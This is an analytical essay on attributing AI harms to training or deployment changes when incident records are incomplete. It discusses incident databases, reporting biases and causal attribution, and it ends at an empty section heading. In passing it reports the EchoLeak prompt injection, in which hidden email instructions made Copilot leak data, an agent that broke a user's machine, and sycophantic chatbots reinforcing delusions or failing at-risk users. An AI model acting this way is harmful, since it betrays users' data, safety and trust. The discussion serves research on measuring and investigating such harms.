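# Attributing AI Harms to Changes in Training or Deployment When Incident Records Are Unreliable

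## What a count of AI incidents contains

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused a harm or contributed to one. For example, a driverless car hits a cyclist, a chatbot encourages a user who is thinking of suicide, or a law firm files a motion citing cases that a language model made up. Several organisations keep public lists of such events, and the lists have grown quickly. When entries about a system multiply soon after its developer changed it, the change may be the cause, whether it was made in training or in deployment. A training change alters the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) through new data, new rewards or fine-tuning. A deployment change alters how the model runs or who can use it without altering the weights, for example through a new system prompt, a memory feature or a looser filter. But entries also multiply when more people use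 the system, when journalists take more interest in it, or when more of the entries are mistaken, and none of these means that the system has become worse.

A count of AI incidents is a count of records, which are entries in a database or official file saying that an incident happened. Many incidents are never recorded, and some records describe incidents that did not happen. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Their working definition includes both actual harms and near misses, which could have done harm but did not.

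### How an entry gets in

The AI Incident Database is an open repository that dates from 2020. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, through a web form, and a human editor decides what to do with it. Under the current rules, set out in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), the editor asks whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped to produce the event, whether someone or something suffered harm or credibly came close to it, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. To judge causation, the editor applies a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Editors normally exclude routine outages, benchmark failures and hallucinations that nobody acted on. They add later articles and lawsuits about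 a listed event as reports under the same incident number, so the incident count is a count of events rather than articles. The database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident, when Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded it in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching systematically. The number of entries in a given month therefore depends partly on what a small group of volunteers and editors happened to read. The rules have also changed over time. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* years of revision in response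 to new technologies and new kinds of harm.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gathers its entries automatically, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the groups that concern AI. A small language model removes what looks irrelevant. A larger one sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news, then classifies the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already on file and merges it with any that match. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that a later article is likely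 to be recorded as a separate event. The OECD has used this method since November 2024 and has been re-annotating older entries, which were produced differently. The monitor has wider coverage than the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues give totals of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the monitor, and 1,460 incidents for the database.

A third public source, the incident tracker of the MIT AI Risk Repository, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to classify each incident by type of risk, cause and severity, based on the database's reports. Mylius (2025) described the tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The classifications are useful for breaking down the database's total, but the tracker cannot confirm that total because any rise in the database will also appear in the tracker.

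For now, mandatory filings contribute little to public counts. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents to national authorities for high-risk systems and to the EU AI Office for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but nobody has a mandate to pool or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires public disclosure. Crash filings for road vehicles are more useful, and Mengesha and colleagues count them among the few sources from which an analyst can read a harm figure directly.

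Companies also sometimes publish figures from their own logs. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is a share of users, whether or not the chatbot harmed them, rather than a count of incidents, but it has a denominator, which a news-based list never does. Companies disclose information about particular incidents less often. The AI Incident Database has invited developers and deployers to respond on the record since 2023, and Richards and colleagues found a response for only 5.8% of new incidents.

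### The headline figures

The press most often cites figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. It reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025; until 2022 the annual figure had stayed under 100. For the OECD monitor, it reports 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase even though they work differently. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both databases rely on news coverage, and Mengesha and colleagues judge that they probably draw on much the same coverage. A surge of press interest in AI would therefore raise both counts.

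The people who keep AI incident records acknowledge that their counts are incomplete and depend on reporting. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, attributes the rise in recorded incidents partly to closer media scrutiny, as Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, and he believes that all reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the database is not a complete count, that it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate of risk, and that its editors do not judge whether the allegations they file are true. They add that merging two duplicate company names can change that company's total even when no new incident has occurred. The OECD does not independently verify the articles it collects and expects them to cover only a subset of events. Our World in Data cautions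 in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that totals for past years keep changing as editors add old cases. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and treats rises and falls in those themes as shifts in media coverage.

Incident totals also make it hard to attribute harm to a particular change in a particular system. They combine different kinds of harm, which can follow different trends. According to Booth, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The totals also count each incident equally, though one may have a single victim and another hundreds. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, so nobody can look up the model's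 history. Even when a record names the product, the name may not identify the version involved because, as Atherton and McGregor point out, a system can change substantially under the same brand.

### Four quantities behind one number

Mengesha and colleagues argue that any raw count runs together at least three things: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how readily harm gets reported. With a term for mistaken entries added, the relation is

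records = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability + false records

or, in symbols, R = E × h × p + F.

Exposure (E) is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, measured in units such as conversations, miles driven, or agent runs. Some unit is necessary, and the choice affects the answer.

The harm rate (h) is the number of true incidents divided by exposure. People usually mean this rate when they ask whether a system has become more dangerous. Aviation shows why the division matters. The AI Incident Database cites the record of air travel as its model, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A bare count of deaths would show this improvement less clearly because people flew much more over that period.

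Reporting probability (p) is the chance that a true incident ends up as a record. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as its source, and document it; the document has to reach a person who reports it; the database has to pick up the report; and the report has to fit the database's definitions. The overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, so it can be very small even if no single stage has a very low chance. If each stage let through half of what reached it, about 1.6% of incidents would become records. News interest, new laws and changes in editorial rules all affect p. If p changes while the amount of harm stays the same, the resulting change in the count is a reporting artefact.

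A false record (F) is a record with no matching incident of the kind the analyst is counting, because the allegation is untrue or the entry is a duplicate or in the wrong category. Whether a record is false therefore depends on what the analyst is counting. For example, a near miss is a valid entry in the AI Incident Database but a false record in a count of injuries. False records are added to the count, whereas the other quantities are multiplied, so false records make up the largest share of the count when true incidents are few. If a developer eliminated a harm, the count would fall only to F.

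Read p as the share of incidents that did get recorded, and the identity is pure bookkeeping; it cannot be wrong, and for the same reason it cannot by itself tell anyone which quantity moved. It does discipline the comparison of two periods. Write f for the share of records that are false. Then R × (1 − f) = E × h × p in each period, and dividing the second period by the first gives

R₂/R₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁) × (1 − f₁)/(1 − f₂).

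The last term is close to 1 when false records are few, and equals 1 when they make up the same share of records in both periods, however numerous they are. The ratio of the two counts is then roughly the product of the ratios for exposure, harm rate and reporting probability. A low reporting probability doesn't distort the comparison if it stays constant, because it cancels. Changes in exposure, reporting probability or the share of false records do distort it. For example, the count rose from 233 to 362, a ratio of 1.55. A 55% growth in the use of AI, with everything else fixed, would produce that rise without any system having become more dangerous.

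### An invented case

Suppose a company updates its AI assistant, and a database holds 40 records of harm from the assistant in the quarter before the update and 120 in the quarter after. Because the case is invented, we know the true values behind these counts. Exposure rose from 10 million conversations to 16 million, the probability that a harm was reported rose from 2% to 2.5%, and the number of false records rose from 4 to 20.

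Before the update, 36 of the 40 records were genuine, representing 2% of 1,800 incidents. Afterwards, 100 of the 120 were genuine, representing 2.5% of 4,000 incidents. The count of records tripled, while the harm rate rose by 39%, from 180 to 250 incidents per million conversations. The tripling is the product of four factors: 1.6 for exposure, 1.39 for the harm rate, 1.25 for reporting and 1.08 for the larger share of false records. Increased use of the assistant contributed more to the tripling than the higher harm rate did.

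An analyst sees only the 40 and the 120, and many other histories would produce the same two numbers. The table shows the true values beside three of those histories.

| | Before | After (true) | After, if the harm rate had not moved | After, if the harm rate had fallen | After, if only harm had risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million conversations) | 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Harm rate (per million) | 180 | 250 | 180 | 125 | 540 |
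| True incidents | 1,800 | 4,000 | 2,880 | 2,000 | 5,400 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 5% | 2% |
| Genuine records | 36 | 100 | 108 | 100 | 108 |
| False records | 4 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| **Records** | **40** | **120** | **120** | **120** | **120** |

In one of these histories, the update made the assistant three times as dangerous per conversation. In another, the assistant became 31% safer, but the share of incidents reaching the database rose from one in fifty to one in twenty. If the company released its usage figures, the analyst could rule out the last column, where exposure stays at 10 million. The analyst could then divide records by conversations, which gives 4 per million before the update and 7.5 after, a rise of 88%. This is much closer than a tripling to the true rise of 39%, but still more than double it. The division doesn't separate the harm rate from the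 reporting probability, and it doesn't remove the false records.

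## What it means to blame a change in training or deployment

Suppose the company behind the invented assistant published everything, and an analyst knew that the true harm rate was 180 incidents per million conversations before the update and 250 after. The analyst still could not say how much harm the update did without deciding what to compare the later rate with. To blame a change is to make the counterfactual claim that fewer people would have come to harm if the same people had used the assistant over the same period without the change. The harm due to the change is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it.

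The 16 million conversations in the quarter after the update led to 4,000 incidents. If the company had kept the old version, and the old incident rate had held for everyone who used it that quarter, there would have been 2,880. The update therefore accounts for 1,120 incidents, just over half of the increase of 2,200 between the two quarters. The rest came from increased use.

"Without the change" also needs to be defined. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who takes two aspirins and loses her headache. If she had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken none, or three, or a different painkiller. Whether the aspirins cured her is a precise question only once somebody picks one of these alternatives, which the paper calls the counterfactual foil. For the update, the foil might be the old version, the new weights without the memory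 feature, or no assistant at all. A company defending its release and a lawyer attacking it can both calculate correctly and still disagree because they chose different foils. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* similarly treats a causal question as well defined only when it specifies the intervention, the population, the comparison and the outcome, so "Is the new model less safe?" is not well defined.

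### A rise in the total and an injury to one person

The figure of 1,120 is a claim about a total, so it does not identify which of the 4,000 incidents would not have happened under the old version. An injured user wants to know whether their own incident would have happened anyway.

The two questions can have very different answers. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023) gives the example of a 20-year-old considering a particular Covid-19 vaccine. If he gets the vaccine, his risk of developing myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is about 3 in 10,000. For another 20-year-old who has had the vaccine and developed myocarditis, the probability that the vaccine caused it is at least 97%.

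That probability is stated as "at least" because even ideal data rarely determine it exactly. Suppose 250 of a million conversations with the updated assistant end in harm, and 180 of the same million would have ended in harm with the old version. If those 180 are all among the 250, the update made the difference in the other 70, or 28% of the harms. If the two groups do not overlap at all, the update prevented 180 harms and caused all 250 that occurred. Both cases produce the same two rates, and nobody can observe how the same conversation would have turned out under both versions. The probability that the update caused a given harm therefore lies between 28% and 100%.

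Dawid and colleagues show that the probability of causation is generally at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, the rate with the suspected cause divided by the rate without it. For the assistant, RR is 250/180, or 1.39. A ratio above 2 puts the probability above one half, which is why civil courts are interested in doubled risks. Because the formula gives only a minimum, the probability can still exceed one half when the ratio is below 2, though people often reason as if it could not. The formula assumes that the injured person resembles the people in the data, and that people exposed to the suspected cause did not already have a different risk from those who were not exposed.

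That last assumption matters a great deal. In one of Musio and Dawid's examples, the population has two groups of equal size. The suspected cause raises the risk from 20% to 80% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 20% in the other, and it reaches mostly people in the group it hurts. The overall rate is 68% both among the people it reached and among those it did not. An analyst who overlooks the groups will conclude that the probability of causation is at most 47%, when the correct range is 71% to 100%. Equal overall rates are therefore compatible with a high probability that the cause produced the harm in an individual case. More data can also narrow the range. In another of their examples, data on an intermediate step through which the cause must act lower the upper limit from 100% to 76%, while the lower limit stays at 60%. For the assistant, the retrieval of a stored memory might be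 such a step.

A quarterly total also ignores when each harm happened. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former military personnel who were exposed to radiation at a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, where 18 would have done so without the test. The radiation may have caused leukaemia in six people who would otherwise have escaped it, and had no effect on the rest. Or it may have brought everyone's leukaemia forward by five years, so that six cases fell inside the 20 years instead of after them and the other 18 also came early. The data would be the same either way, although the radiation contributed to a quarter of the cases in the first scenario and all of them in the second. Choosing between the two would require knowing how radiation causes leukaemia,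 and more cases would not help. Similarly, the figure of 1,120 for the assistant leaves out any user whom the update harmed in April and whom the old version would have harmed in June.

An analyst can therefore prove that the update raised the total without being able to prove that it caused any particular injury. An analyst can also be almost certain that a change caused one particular harm without knowing whether it raised the total. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent (a system that carries out tasks by acting on a computer or online) that had remote access to a user's machine and made changes that left it unusable. The agent could not have broken the machine without that access, so the access was almost certainly a cause. But the case provides no evidence that agents with such access do more damage overall than agents without it, or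 than people who do the same work by hand.

Few records support either kind of claim this well. The AI Incident Database's editors apply a but-for test, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* concedes that the answer may be impossible to know because nobody can observe the counterfactual. Even developers may not know exactly what was running, because customers modify systems and logs can be incomplete or lost. An incident that lasts for months may also involve several versions of the system.

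### Training, deployment and exposure

An analyst can sort a change into one of these three kinds by asking what the company would have to do to reverse it. It would reverse a training change by restoring the earlier weights, and a deployment change by keeping the weights and restoring a setting, a feature or a rule about who has access. If people only started using the product more, or for different things, the company has nothing to reverse, and the change is one of exposure.

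A case is easy when the weights stay the same and only the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every conversation) changes, although the effect can look like a change in the model itself. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had modified the system prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The cause was a deployment change, which the company could reverse by editing text.

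Switching on memory is also a deployment change, but its effects are harder to attribute. The model's input now includes notes from earlier conversations, and as these accumulate, the harm rate can climb for weeks with no further release. An analyst who looks for a cause near the date of the climb will miss the real one. Switching memory off doesn't undo all its effects, because users keep the habits and beliefs they formed while it was on, so the right comparison is with a period in which memory was never on.

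Giving an agent new tools makes some harms possible for the first time. Without an email tool, an agent's rate of sending damaging emails is zero, so every such incident depends on the tool. The model's weights may also be a cause, since a different model with the same tool might not have sent the email. New tools can also raise harm per run while harm per action stays level, because a run in which the agent can spend money and delete files contains more opportunities for harm than one in which it can only search the web.

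Opening a product to teenagers is a deployment change, because the company decided whom to admit, even though nothing changes for existing users. Suppose an assistant causes 180 incidents per million conversations with adults and 400 per million with teenagers, and that admitting teenagers adds 2 million conversations to the adults' 10 million. Incidents rise from 1,800 to 2,600, and the average rate rises from 180 to 217 per million, although no individual faces a greater risk per conversation than before. Anyone asking whether the company should have admitted teenagers must count the additional 800 incidents against that decision, less any that the same teenagers would have suffered with another chatbot. But if the company released new weights in the same month, and the question is whether those weights did harm, the analyst has to exclude the teenagers' incidents and compare adults' incident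 rates before and after the release, since no teenagers used the old weights.

The hardest case is when a chatbot stays the same but people who used to ask it about spreadsheets begin to confide in it about their marriages or their despair. The harm rate per conversation may rise a great deal, and a comparison of software versions will find no difference. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome, and a component cause as any condition in that set. How many cases a component cause contributes to depends on how common the other components are. A model that tends to agree with whatever the user says may do little harm in conversations about spreadsheets and a lot among users in crisis. The harm rate therefore depends on both the model and its users, and it can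 change when only the users do.

Whether an analyst should filter out the confiding depends on whether it would have happened without the change. If people confide because the company switched on memory or trained a warmer tone, the confiding is one of the ways the change does harm, and an analyst who filters it out by comparing only conversations on similar topics will understate the damage. If people confide because a rival service closed, they would have done so under the old version too, and the analyst should filter it out. Holding the users fixed, as in the definition of blame above, therefore measures an update's effect per conversation but can miss part of the release's total effect. Suppose the memory feature attracted 2 million of the assistant's 16 million conversations. Without the update there would have been 14 million, leading to 2,520 incidents at the old rate, so the release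 as a whole would account for 1,480 incidents instead of 1,120.

A company that left its chatbot unchanged can still bear some blame for harms, depending on what the chatbot is compared with. The company did nothing if the comparison is with last year's chatbot, but it may have failed to prevent many harms if the comparison is with a version that has a filter for users in crisis.

### Two changes that act together

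The update to the invented assistant changed its weights and added a memory feature. The table gives the harm rate per million conversations with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory off** | 180 | 200 |
| **Memory on** | 190 | 250 |

The new weights alone add 20 incidents, and memory alone adds 10. Together they add 70, 40 more than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen if the new weights made the model more inclined to agree with users, and memory brought back a delusion a user had voiced the week before. Some conversations would then end in harm only when both changes were present. After its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI suspected a similar interaction among changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

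How much of the increase of 70 we attribute to training depends on which change we remove first. If we start from the full update and remove the new weights first, the rate falls from 250 to 190, so training accounts for 60 and memory for the remaining 10. If we remove the memory feature first, the rate falls to 200, so memory accounts for 50 and training for the remaining 20.

A standard solution is the Shapley average, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It averages each change's contribution over all possible orders, so training gets (60 + 20)/2 = 40 and deployment gets (10 + 50)/2 = 30. These figures look like measurements because they add up to 70 and do not depend on the order, but they rest on a choice to give each change its separate effect plus half of the 40 that arise only in combination. Another rule might divide the 40 in proportion to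 the separate effects, two to one, which would give training about 47. Both rules fit the table, and the table already contains the true rate for every combination, so measuring more rates could not favour one rule over the other. Identifying the individual conversations that went wrong only because both changes were present would not help either. Removing either change would have prevented the harm in each of those conversations, so each change is fully a cause.

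Rothman and Greenland show that this is a general feature of causes that interact. In their made-up figures for head and neck cancer, people who smoke and drink have 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 if they did not smoke and 4 if they did not drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of their cases and alcohol for 67%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases need both causes and count towards each. In the assistant's case, removing the new weights prevents 60 incidents and removing memory prevents 50. These add up to 110, although incidents rose by only 70.

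Rothman and Greenland also discuss yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and considers it genetic. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some of the birds white corn, considers it dietary. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation to either genes or diet. Similarly, a laboratory that tests several models under one system prompt will tend to trace a failure to training, while a customer who tries several prompts on one model will tend to trace the same failure to deployment.

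A company deciding what to withdraw needs to know that the rate would be 190 with the old weights and memory on, 200 with the new weights and memory off, and 180 with the old weights and memory off. Experiments can in principle establish all three rates. The company doesn't need the split for this decision, but the split matters when somebody has to divide a bill, which Greenland and Robins call "a legal rather than a scientific problem". They point out that people with lung cancer who had both smoked and worked with asbestos usually received full compensation from the party responsible for the asbestos, although smoking was just as necessary as asbestos in the cases that required both.

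### Investigating a single incident

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework, modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, for finding the causes of individual agent incidents. They sort causes into three groups. System factors are features that stay the same between uses: the training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as a vague task, a faulty tool, or a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the visible failures closest to the harm, in observing inputs, understanding them, choosing an action, or carrying it out. The label does not imply that agents think as people do.

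These groups do not match the division between training and deployment. New rewards and a new system prompt are both system factors, while new tools count as context, so an investigator who wants to know what to roll back has to sort the causes again. Ezell and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. A reward function is part of the system, for example, but it encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise using whichever category makes the remedy clearest, which is sensible for preventing future incidents but doesn't divide the blame for one that has already happened.

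To test the possible causes, Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. The logs should contain the prompts, any outside text that reached the model, its reasoning traces (the intermediate text it produces before acting) and its actions. Outside text mainly helps to identify contextual factors. Reasoning traces can help with all three groups of causes, though they do not always reflect the process that led to the action. The documentation should include the exact version, a log of what changed between versions, and settings such as the random seed, which an investigator may need to reconstruct the incident. The tool records should cover what each tool allowed the agent to do and any errors. Ezell and colleagues would put the version and redacted logs in the incident report, and have developers keep the fuller, more sensitive material for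 investigators who request it.

They use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how little an outsider can establish without such data. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information. An outsider can tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding failed to filter the malicious input and that Copilot had access to the inbox where the email arrived, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or distinguished them and followed them anyway. These failures might well need different repairs.

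Even with complete data, the framework explains single incidents, and combining those explanations does not give an estimate of a change's total effect. If a hundred investigations all found that memory had played a part, some of the hundred users might still have come to harm without it, and the investigations would not show how many other users had avoided harm because of memory. Complete data are also rare, because news-based databases contain almost none of what Ezell and colleagues ask for, and developers may not keep it for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

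## When reporting changes and the harm does not

In the invented case of the updated assistant, the probability that an incident was recorded rose from 2% to 2.5%, which alone raised the count by 25%. Nobody can observe such a shift directly in a real system, so an analyst has to work out what could have changed the reporting probability and what traces that change would leave in the records.

### Six filters between harm and record

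Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people bad advice about medicine doses, and all of them become ill. The table applies the six-stage funnel of Mengesha and colleagues to these 1,000 incidents, with an invented pass rate for each filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the illness | 80% | 800 |
| Recognition | Someone traces it to the chatbot | 50% | 400 |
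| Recording | Someone documents it, and the document survives | 70% | 280 |
| Disclosure | The document reaches a person who reports it | 30% | 84 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 40% | 34 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definitions | 90% | 30 |

About 97% of the incidents never reach the database. Small improvements at each filter compound. If the share of incidents passing each filter rose by a tenth of its value (80% to 88%, 50% to 55%, and so on), the database would hold 54 records instead of 30, an increase of 77%. An improvement of less than 8% at each filter would be enough to produce the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025, and nobody measures the filters closely enough to notice changes of that size. The filters also tend to change together, because one widely reported death can make users more alert, prompt families to search old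 chat logs, and send journalists looking for similar cases.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, harms are most likely to reach incident records when they are sudden, dramatic and plainly due to AI, and when the victims speak English and have the means to complain. Examples are a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates and a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral. Algorithmic bias that comes out through litigation has a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harms are rarely recorded. If a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes, no single applicant may be able to afford a lawsuit, and the lender may replace the model before anyone has described the pattern.

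The share of incidents already reported limits how far better reporting can inflate a count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator, through its main reporting system and at least ten others. Better reporting could multiply the count of these collisions by at most 1.1, so if the records doubled, most of the increase would have to come from additional collisions or false records. At the 3% reporting rate in the table, better reporting alone could multiply the count by 33.

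### Publicity

Several recent deaths and lawsuits have drawn press attention to chatbots and self-harm. In one of the best-known cases, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly deepened his distress. OpenAI denies that the chatbot contributed to his death (Voice&Data, 2026). Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or articles about a general pattern rather than an event. After excluding these, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

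Mengesha and colleagues also estimated, from usage data and OpenAI's figures, that chatbots responded badly to at-risk users in 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate rose by about 70%, while the entries rose almost tenfold. The comparison is rough, since a bad response is not an injury and the estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. It still suggests that most of the growth in entries came from coverage. It is similarly unclear how much of the jump in reported loss-of-control incidents in July 2026 came from coverage.

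Reporting on a harm can also fall because journalists lose interest in it. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) sorted the AI Incident Database's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were both prominent topics between 2015 and 2018. Afterwards, reports about cars kept growing while reports about robots fell sharply, which the paper attributes to a shift in journalists' interest. The paper had no data on how many robots were in use or how often they hurt people, so the robots may also have become safer, and an analyst could not tell from the reports alone.

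Growing awareness makes a trend over many years look steeper than it is. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) pointed out this problem in that year's AI Index, noting that tracking had improved as awareness grew, so the record of earlier incidents may be less complete.

### Editors and late entries

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. Their explanation appears on the database's own blog, but they wrote it as business students doing coursework and offer no evidence for it. The database's editors gave a different impression in December 2022, when they wrote in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) that they had more than doubled the number of indexed incidents that year. They mentioned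 a backlog in the review queue, but it consisted of items that did not meet the definition of an incident, such as warnings about harms that had not yet happened.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the editors and the students counted different things. The editors counted incidents by the date of entry. If the students counted reports by the date of the event or of the article, both could be right, because editors who spent 2022 entering older cases would have enlarged the database without adding much to the total for 2022. Neither post establishes that this happened. Anyone who uses the database to study a change in 2022 should first find out which date the chart uses.

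Late entries affect the counts for every recent period. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2024), a chapter of that year's AI Index, reported 123 incidents for 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported 233 for 2024 and called this a 56.4% increase, which implies about 149 for 2023, about 21% more than first published.

Counts for the most recent months are the least complete, and analysts can mistake the shortfall for progress. Surfshark (2024), a company that sells privacy software, downloaded the data on 16 January 2024 and found 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters of 2023. It suggested that companies were starting to prevent incidents. These figures total 123, so they do not include the 26 or so incidents that editors added over the following year. Even if all 26 had happened in the second half of 2023, that half would have had 62 incidents, compared with 87 in the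 first. Late entry could explain part of the fall but probably not all of it. Prevention, the end of the first wave of stories about ChatGPT, or both might explain the rest.

The figures for 2025 also differ. In January 2026, Voice&Data reported 346 incidents, from an analysis by the news site Cybernews, while Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives 362. Sixteen late entries would explain the difference, and would mean growth of 5%, compared with 21% for 2023. But Cybernews sorted the incidents itself and may have merged or excluded some, and neither publication describes its counting in enough detail to show which explanation is right. Comparing two dated copies of the database would settle the question, because late entries would be missing from the earlier copy.

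The 2026 chapter also repeats the figure of 233 for 2024 from the previous year's chapter. If Stanford HAI reused that figure instead of recounting, it compared two totals counted about equally soon after each year ended. That is fairer than using a recount, which would have compared a nearly complete count for 2024 with an incomplete one for 2025 and understated the rise.

### Changed rules and better sensors

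A change in reporting rules can immediately change the number of recorded crashes. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, which do all the driving, or with driver assistance, which needs an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes of automated vehicles from 16 June 2025, with exceptions such as crashes that involve no other vehicle. Some minor crashes that would have led to a report before the change therefore no longer did.

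The amendment also changed the number of reports per crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that only one company now has to report when several share responsibility for a vehicle, unless the others have different information. The one-day deadline has ended (Mayer Brown, 2025), and companies now have five days to report severe crashes and until the middle of the following month to report the rest. The latest month in the file may therefore be less complete than it would have been under the old rules.

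A robotaxi company that updated its driving software in June 2025 would probably have seen its reports fall even if the update had no effect, because NHTSA's crash-reporting order changed on 16 June. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after that date in separate files. To combine them, an analyst should keep only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an air bag deployed, and merge reports of the same crash. This gives a count of crashes but not a rate per mile, because the order does not require companies to report mileage.

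A change in technology can affect how many incidents are reported even when the reporting rules stay the same. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Similarly, if one manufacturer's software update improves both driving and crash detection, the increase in detected crashes can hide a drop in actual crashes. A chatbot company creates the same problem when it adds a button for reporting harmful replies, particularly if it releases the button with a new model.

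### What drug safety learned

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how voluntary reports of adverse reactions to new anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of the second year on the market and then declined, although doctors continued to prescribe the drugs. This was probably because doctors report reactions to a new drug more readily than reactions they have come to expect. If AI products followed this pattern, known as the Weber effect, incident reports would rise after each major release and later fall, and the company might credit the fall to a fix that had done nothing.

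Researchers use the term stimulated reporting for a surge of reports after a warning or a news story. *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes an extreme case. The manufacturer of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' appearance and inactive ingredients, but not the active ingredient. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of adverse reactions in about 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, while newspapers and television covered patients' complaints, it received more than 1,400. Many of these patients did feel ill, but some may have blamed the tablets for symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. The publicity may have prompted mistaken reports as well as true ones.

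Neither pattern is universal. Hoffman and colleagues (2014) looked for the Weber effect in US reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, and most did not show it. In a separate study published the same year, Hoffman and colleagues found little sign that safety alerts from the US drug regulator generally set off a surge in reports. An analyst therefore cannot subtract a standard surge from the records that follow a release or a scandal, and has to look for evidence of one in each case.

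### Comparing severe with mild cases

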